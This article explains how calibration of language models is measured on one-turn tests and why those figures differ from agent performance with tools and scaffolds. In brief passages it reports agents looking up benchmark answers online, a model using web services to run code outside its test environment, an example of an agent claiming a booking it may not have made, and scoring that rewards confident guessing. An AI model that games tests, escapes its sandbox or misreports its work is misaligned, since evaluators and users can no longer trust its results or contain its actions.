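# One-Turn, No-Tool Evaluation and Agent Performance: What Calibration Measured on a Single Attempt Can and Cannot Show

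## What is a one-turn evaluation, and what does calibration mean?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Developers, governments and outside researchers test these models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For years the usual evaluation worked like a written exam, in which the model answered a question and got a mark. Many still do, and some also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, so that researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy. People increasingly use the same models as agents, which search the web, run programs and correct their own work over many steps. The same model can perform differently as an agent than on an exam-style evaluation, and the appropriate level of confidence can differ too.

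A one-turn evaluation gives the model one attempt per item, with no tools or feedback. Many current models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. An evaluator may switch this on or off and has to state which. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it acts through tools, receives the results and continues until it submits or stops. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop.

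### One question in two tests

An example question is how many days separate the launch of Sputnik 1 from the first Moon landing, using Universal Time dates. The answer is 4,307, counting from 4 October 1957 to 20 July 1969.

In a one-turn test, the evaluator's software sends this question with instructions about the format of the reply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The model has to recall both dates, count the leap years and subtract, all in its own text. Suppose it recalls the launch date as 5 October, the local date at the launch site, and answers 4,306 with 70% confidence. A grader, which may be a simple matching rule or a second language model, compares the answer with the reference and records a confidence of 0.70 and an outcome of 0, for incorrect. The test then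 moves on without any feedback to the model.

Now an agent built on the same model gets the question. It searches, finds a page that gives the launch date in local time, runs a two-line program and gets 4,306. A second page puts the launch at 19:28 Universal Time on 4 October. The agent reruns the program with this earlier date and submits the new result, 4,307.

| | One-turn test | Agent |
|---|---|---|
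| Information | The prompt, plus what the model retains from training | Also web pages, files and program output |
| Actions | One written response | Searches, code, edits, then a submission |
| Feedback | None | Error messages, test results, conflicting sources |
| Attempts | One | Repeated tries within a run, sometimes several runs |
| Budget | A cap on the length of the response and any hidden reasoning | Caps on text, steps, time or money for the whole run |
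| Stopping rule | The response ends | The model submits, or the scaffold halts it |

These differences interact. A second try helps most when feedback has shown that the first one failed, and feedback does little for an agent with no budget left to act on it. Since the scaffold supplies most of the right-hand column, an agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, makes the same point, using the word "harness" for the scaffold.

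The protocol is the full set of test conditions (tools, attempts, feedback, budget, prompt and scoring). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers) and the company that serves the model. Evaluators also adjust the protocol to get the best performance a model can give. This work, called elicitation, can involve prompts, tools, budget or training. NAAIMES recommends tuning on different items from those used for the reported score, because otherwise the tuning may fit the test items instead of the ability being tested.

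When a system attempts each task several times, an evaluator can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. With one attempt the two measures are equal, so a one-turn test cannot distinguish a system that sometimes succeeds from one that always does.

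### Calibration and discrimination

Let c be the confidence that a model attaches to an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

where the bar reads "given". Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. This is a property of many forecasts together. The wrong answer about Sputnik is compatible with perfect calibration, since a calibrated model gets three in ten of its 70% answers wrong. Nor does calibration require accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is wrong every time and attaches 0% to every answer. Its calibration error is zero.

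The usual summary statistic is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers behind it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the bins. Overconfidence is a cruder measure, equal to the mean stated confidence minus the actual success rate when that difference is positive. Suppose a model states 50% confidence on the hard half of a test and gets 30% right, and states 70% confidence on the easy half and gets 90% right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so it shows no overconfidence overall, but its ECE is 0.20.

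ECE figures depend on how the error is calculated and how the model is prompted. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that the number and placement of bins can change which method ranks first, and that small samples bias the estimate. Some benchmarks report a root-mean-square version, which gives large gaps more weight by squaring them before averaging. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, added a request that the model explain its confidence score. On a set of simple mathematics problems, the root-mean-square calibration error of OpenAI's o3 fell from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy stayed at about 97%. Since the model itself had not changed, any calibration figure is best treated as describing a model under a particular protocol.

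The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − Y_i)²

A forecaster does best on this score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for stating a probability of c is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which simplifies to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when c equals q. The second comes from uncertainty that remains even for an honest and well-informed forecaster.

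Discrimination is the ability of confidence to rank successes above failures, whatever its average level. Its standard measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one received higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

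Perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. The treatment of ties matters for language models because they often reuse a few round numbers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that counts only strict wins, so a model with the same confidence on every item would score 0.

Three imaginary models, each right on 60% of the items, show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart.

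| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on every item | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Sorted | 90% on half the items (90% right), 30% on the other half (30% right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

For the flat model, all answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The inflated model has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, but its 90% answers are all right and its 80% answers are all wrong, so a user who knew this could accept or reject every answer without a mistake. Recalibration, which maps each stated confidence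 level to the accuracy observed at that level, would completely correct the inflated model's confidence. It wouldn't help the flat model, because all of that model's answers have the same confidence.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates easy items from hard ones. In a classical decomposition that Lin and colleagues cite, the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separation, plus a term for the overall success rate. For the sorted model, this is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. A low Brier score may therefore reflect good calibration, good separation or an easy test. The most accurate of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did not have the best Brier score.

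### Where the confidence comes from, and when

A model's confidence can be a figure it states in its text, such as "80%", or a separate number that researchers read from its internal computation. Language models produce text in small units called tokens and assign a probability to each candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string.

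A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them on the same items and finds that stated confidence is on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that was right on about 16% of items, had an ECE of 0.50 with token probabilities and 0.78 with stated confidence. These results don't show that token probabilities are better in general, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal performs better can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also warns against treating the signals as interchangeable, and notes that stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are what users actually rely on.

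Another drawback is that token probabilities apply to exact wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a model splits the probability between them. The problem is worse for agents, because the string is a long record of searches and edits, and many different records can succeed at the same task.

Confidence can be measured before or after an attempt. In-advance confidence is the model's estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a task it hasn't yet attempted. After-the-fact confidence is its estimate of how likely the answer it has produced is to be right. A one-turn prompt that asks for an answer and then a confidence score measures after-the-fact confidence. The only new information the model has by then is its own reasoning, whereas an agent may also have search results and failed tests from an hour of work.

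Forecasts made before and after an attempt can both be calibrated and still give different numbers. An ideal forecast made beforehand is the average of the ideal after-the-fact forecasts over all the ways the attempt might go. An agent might reasonably start at 80% and finish at 97% on one run and 15% on another. In practice, the timing also affects how informative a forecast is. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares agents' confidence at the final step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points on runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 on runs that did not, so most of the separation appeared late. Studies that ask agents before they start therefore measure a different forecast from studies that ask at the end, even on identical tasks.

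### Two different events

One-turn calibration concerns this probability:

P(correct | item, one attempt, no tools)

Someone about to hand a job to an agent needs another:

P(task succeeds | task, scaffold, tools, budget)

Both probabilities hold the model fixed, but they differ in the event before the bar and the conditions after it. "Correct" describes text that matches a reference, while "succeeds" often describes a state of the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report at the end of its run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database.

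A forecast can therefore be right about a model's single attempt without tools and wrong about its performance as an agent. Suppose a model answers obscure date questions from memory, gives each answer a 20% chance of being correct, and gets 20% right. It is calibrated on that test, but with a search tool it might get 95% right, which would make the same forecast 75 points too low. The forecast can also be too high. A model may describe the correct repair for a software fault nine times in ten, with 90% confidence, but complete the repair only half the time as an agent because it edits the wrong file or exhausts its budget. In both cases the model's confidence matched its results on the one-turn test, and the mistake was to apply that confidence to agent work. Evaluators discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability it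 is said to measure. A no-tools test can be a highly valid measure of unaided knowledge but a poor measure of whether an agent will complete its work.

Even the first probability is only partly visible in a one-turn test. A model's answers vary from run to run, and NAAIMES notes that some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. A single attempt yields one success or failure per item, so the evaluator can check only the average success rate across items with similar confidence. Suppose two models each give 70% confidence on a set of items and get 70% of them right. The first has a 70% chance of succeeding on each item, while the second always succeeds on 70% of the items and always fails on the rest. Their one-turn calibration is identical, but retries would help only the first model.

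There is also no general formula for converting the first probability into the second. Such a formula would need to include how often a search returns the right page and how often a tool fails. A model cannot learn these facts about the environment by examining its own knowledge. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) raises the same difficulty for the standard methods of correcting calibration. Temperature scaling, for example, adjusts a model's probabilities with a single fitted number and was designed for static, one-off predictions.

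Researchers who study agents have therefore begun to specify which event a confidence estimate should predict. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available when the question is asked. Earlier work asked for the probability that a model knows an answer. Researchers also need to distinguish confidence in the next action from confidence in the final result of a run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, observes that existing training methods score an agent's confidence against the correctness of its current decision. Hathidara instead scored each step's confidence against the run's final outcome, using recorded runs of a small agent in text games and a simulated shop. Before this training,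 the agent's step-by-step confidence predicted the outcome barely better than chance. Afterwards, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.85.

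## How well calibrated are models when they answer once, without tools?

Early research on one-turn calibration gave encouraging results. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt set out the options in a suitable format. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability of each option's letter. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and they used the probability of "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These estimates worked well on familiar tasks but were less well calibrated on new ones.

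OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that training a model to be an assistant can damage its calibration. The report plotted confidence against accuracy for two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The version trained only to predict text had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After the further training, its ECE was 0.074. Both numbers come from token probabilities, which companies now often withhold, so most tests of current commercial models ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

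### Humanity's Last Exam

Models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated on much harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Phan and colleagues ask each question once, at temperature zero where the model supports it, and use OpenAI's o3-mini to compare the answer with the reference. They calculate a root-mean-square calibration error from the stated confidence. At launch, they found calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

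In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored far better, and Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI checked whether it was really better calibrated. As a baseline, they kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error with random confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
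| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

Three of the models did worse than random, and o3 did not do significantly better. o3's confidence scores covered the range almost evenly, but its accuracy did not visibly rise as confidence increased.

When accuracy is low, a model can cut its calibration error just by lowering its confidence. If a model gets 20% of the questions right and gives every answer the same confidence, its error is 70 points at 90% confidence, 35 at 55% and zero at 20%. In all three cases, the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For the four OpenAI models, the measured error is within three points of mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 35 points for o3, 59 for o4-mini, 83 for o3-mini and 85 for o1. The random baseline's error also varies by model because random scores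 average 50%, which is nearer to o3's accuracy than to o1's.

Accuracy has risen considerably since then, which also lowers calibration error even if confidence stays the same. If a model's stated confidence is 100% on every question, its calibration error is 100 minus its accuracy. The last column below gives that figure for several models, based on results Phan and colleagues had published by May 2026.

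| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 32 points below o1's, but still within three points of what it would be if the model were certain of every answer. Its improvement over o1 therefore comes almost entirely from answering more questions correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro is less extreme, but its error is also higher than random confidence scores would produce, which is about 29% for a model that is right half the time. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%. The second most accurate had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard.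 Giving 67% confidence to every answer would produce the same error, so the low error doesn't show that the model's confidence is informative.

Calibration error's dependence on accuracy matters when people treat the error as a measure of safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presents a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including one for miscalibration on HLE. A model's score on that test can improve because the model has learned more chemistry, even if it claims certainty just as readily. The effect grows as accuracy approaches 100%. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80% right, so if it claimed certainty on every question, its calibration error would be only about 20%.

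HLE also tends to exaggerate overconfidence because of how its developers chose the questions. They accepted an exact-answer question for human review only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. This filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If such a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, it gets 700 right. A test built from the 300 it missed would show 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes, so a weaker version of the effect likely remains.

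Wrong reference answers add to the problem, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is then scored as confidently wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. Phan and colleagues partly replicated this finding and now maintain a continually corrected version of HLE. They had already removed questions that a web search would easily answer, which makes HLE a better test of unaided ability but also makes it harder to judge from HLE how much a search tool would help.

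### Difficulty, wording and reasoning

The same models' calibration was very different when Han and colleagues repeated their test on GSM8k, the simple mathematics problems mentioned earlier. o1's accuracy rose from 8% on HLE to 96%, while its mean confidence rose only from 93% to 100%. Its calibration error fell from 83% to 4%, because a model that is almost always certain is well calibrated on a test where it is almost always right. o3's accuracy rose from 20% to 97% and its confidence from 55% to 84%. Its calibration error on GSM8k was 24%, this time from underconfidence, not overconfidence. o1 was therefore better calibrated than o3 on GSM8k, the reverse of their order on HLE, although o3 had adjusted its confidence more in response to difficulty.

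Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was very overconfident on HLE, tied for first place in calibration on *ConfidenceBench*, a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. It answered 82.7% of them correctly, with a Brier score of 0.103. Stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given a worse score of 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The two tests differ in format, subject and difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference in calibration.

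Results on *ConfidenceBench* also varied by question type. Nearly all of the fifteen models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books. On questions meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that. Five of the fifteen had an overall Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with 25% confidence.

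The wording of the confidence request can matter as much as the questions. Han and colleagues found that asking o3 to justify its confidence reduced its calibration error on GSM8k and eliminated its confidence scores between 0% and 50%. The same request did not affect the calibration error of the other three models. o3 didn't give the justification, so the improvement can't have come from explaining its confidence in the visible answer. Asking small models only for a percentage may reveal almost nothing about whether their answers are correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

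A model may nevertheless have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the lists of numbers that models compute internally as they process text. Each list can be treated as a point in space. The paper identifies one direction in that space that tracks whether an answer is accurate, with good calibration, and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two directions are almost at right angles, so moving along one hardly affects the other. The researchers then read the internal accuracy estimate and adjusted the model's computation so that its stated confidence would match. This reduced calibration error in every model they evaluated. A poor calibration score for stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks internal information about when it is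 wrong.

There is less evidence about hidden reasoning. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. All three settings used some reasoning, and a Brier score also improves when accuracy does, so these results can't show how turning reasoning on affects calibration by itself. Training a model to reason may have a different effect from letting it reason for longer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, found that training for reasoning can make them worse at this.

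### Guessing and the "hallucination rate"

Some overconfidence may come from how developers score answers. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns more on average than declining, even when the model's best answer has only a 1% chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that optimising models for such scores encourages confident guesses.

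Penalties for errors change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of nine points, it should wait for 90%.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, cited the incentive to attempt every question when it launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall. The benchmark uses the one-point penalty, and its net score is in effect the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

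hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) shows that a model can be accurate and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, but its net score was 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got only about 59% of the questions right but fewer than 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

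Other leading models guessed much more often. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, respectively, both at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Accuracy rose only modestly when the rate fell from 92% to 51%, which suggests that the main change in GPT-6 Astra was that it declined to answer more often.

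A hallucination rate does not measure calibration error, because it does not use stated confidence. A model that answers all 100 questions on a test with 60% confidence and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it guessed on all 40 questions it didn't know instead of declining. A second model answers 64 questions with 50% confidence, gets 60 right and declines the other 36. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but it is underconfident by 44 points on the answers it gives. A low hallucination rate combined with high accuracy is still some evidence of self-knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on roughly 93% of the questions where it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, which it could hardly have done without some ability to recognise what it knew.

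### Training for calibration

The same incentive operates during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence c with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward, Y:

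reward = Y − (c − Y)²

For an answer with probability q of being right, the expected reward works out as

q² − (c − q)²

As with the Brier score, a model does best by stating a confidence c equal to q, its chance of being right. Its expected reward is then q², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not encourage that choice, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.21 points on average. Under the combined reward, the absurd answer earns 0 and the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average.

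In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the ECE was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the combined one, at nearly the same accuracy. Calibration also improved on datasets not used for training. Developers can therefore reduce much of a model's one-turn overconfidence by changing the reward. However, the q that the model learns to report is still its chance of success under the training conditions. If it trains without tools, the model gets no practice in judging whether a search or a program will work.

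Even without tools, a calibration result holds only for questions like those in the test. On GSM8k, o1 was right about 96% of the time when it claimed near-certainty. On HLE, it also gave high confidence to most of its answers but was right 8% of the time. A user who corrected o1's confidence based on one test and applied that correction to the other would be off by more than 80 percentage points. When the questions, prompt and reasoning setting do match, a one-turn test gives direct evidence of how far to trust a model's percentages, and running it on thousands of questions takes few resources.

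## How much do tools and scaffolds change what a model can do?

Tools can double a model's score or hardly change it, depending on whether the task needs something the model lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has an example of each. Chartography is a set of 100 tasks about specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the image and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code on it. ArXivMath is a set of 49 problems from recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 attempted each problem four times and scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a difference of five answers out of 196.

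Tools can also shrink the differences between models. Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 on Chartography by 13 points without tools but by only about 3 with them. Someone choosing between the two for chart work with tools would therefore overestimate the difference if they relied on the no-tools scores.

### What tools add

Web search supplies facts a model cannot recall reliably or that are newer than its training data. Code execution replaces calculation in text, where a model can drop a digit and carry the mistake to the end. Files preserve notes and partial results that could otherwise be lost when a long task outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

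Tools also let an agent test an answer before submitting it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, from web navigation to customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search the logs from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours. Agents that checked their work with tools, for example by writing tests for their own code, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. The checks may not have caused all of that difference, since an agent close to a solution has more to check.

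Companies report substantial gains from tools even on HLE, which excludes easily searched questions. Five of the score pairs below come from Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card, *Kimi K3*. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces the pairs DeepSeek published for its own models, and the Hacker News thread *System Card* quotes Anthropic's pair for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | HLE without tools (%) | HLE with tools (%) | Gain (points) |
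|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

The three Claude models have the highest scores without tools and gain the least from them. They have less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. Mythos 5's gain equals 13% of the questions it missed without tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's equals 30%. The ranking also changes, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 without tools and 2 points ahead with them. However, the companies did not all use the same tools, and DeepSeek did not describe its own in detail, so some of these differences may come from the tools rather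 than the models.

Even the no-tools scores depend partly on software outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable's safeguards block some requests, which a different model then answers. That probably explains part of the 6-point difference between their no-tools scores.

An agent that can search the web may also find a test's answers instead of working them out. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the reference answers online. When Anthropic runs HLE with tools, it blocks sites known to discuss the test, has another Claude model review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if it came from such a site. It also lets the model open only web addresses that have appeared in its search results or on earlier pages. Anthropic added this restriction after finding that a model with unrestricted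 access could use public web services to run its own code outside the test environment. The cases that reviewers catch have little effect on scores. In February Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more cases.

### How tools get in the way

Tool calls have to follow an exact format, and models often get it wrong. On two benchmarks of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Agents that corrected such an error were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed.

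Some models have much more trouble than others producing output in the format a scaffold requires. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven existing agent benchmarks into one scaffold and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. Output that the scaffold could not interpret accounted for 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures, and faulty reasoning accounted for 32%. For Qwen3-235B, faulty reasoning accounted for 72% of failures, and malformed calls or calls to nonexistent tools accounted for another 14%.

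A correct tool call can still return something useless or misleading. Zhu and colleagues ran two search benchmarks both on the live web and on saved copies of the relevant pages. On one, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% on the saved pages. On the other, GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6% on the live web and 68.3% on the saved pages. In the live runs, some pages had disappeared, and some sites returned garbled text to block automated visitors. Other pages contained so many adverts and menus that they used up the agent's token budget. But the saved collection was also far smaller than the web, which probably made the right page easier to find, so these results don't show how much of the gap bad pages caused.

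Some failures come from the scaffold or the test environment. Kapoor and colleagues found a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to give an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Models sometimes followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they had no answer, and the explanation was scored as a wrong answer.

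### Five models in three scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran the same models in three scaffolds to measure how much the scaffold matters. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each, and published the predictions before collecting the data.

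In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between planning and using tools in a single loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles, dividing the task into parts, carrying them out, and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest effect. On Level 2 it got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 points. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model.

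| Model | Level 1 gap (points) | Level 2 gap (points) | Level 2 gap if runs lost to a software defect count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The defect affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its published client software couldn't read, which made the run fail. This happened mostly to Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds on Level 2. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, which is equivalent to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If all of them would have failed anyway, the gap is 14 points.

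Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the Claude models, where Haiku is the weakest and Opus the strongest, this held on Level 1 but not on Level 2. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive than Opus, so sensitivity varies even among strong models. The gaps between GPT-5.5's scores with the three scaffolds may even be due to chance, because the best of three noisy scores will usually be a few points above the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good.

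Starace also predicted that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2. It did for the Claude models, but for Gemini and GPT-5.5 its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Another prediction was that planner-then-executor would do especially well on questions with attached documents. The data didn't support this, although only 16 questions had such documents.

ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds, planner-then-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater, had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's gap therefore reflects both the tools and how the work was organised. The two planning scaffolds are easier to compare because their tools were identical. On Level 1, Haiku got only 22.6% right in planner-then-executor, clearly less than in Planner-Actor-Rater. On Level 2, Gemini got 86.0% right in planner-then-executor and 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater, though the uncertainty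 ranges overlap. So how the work is organised can matter even when the tools stay the same, and the best scaffold may differ by model.

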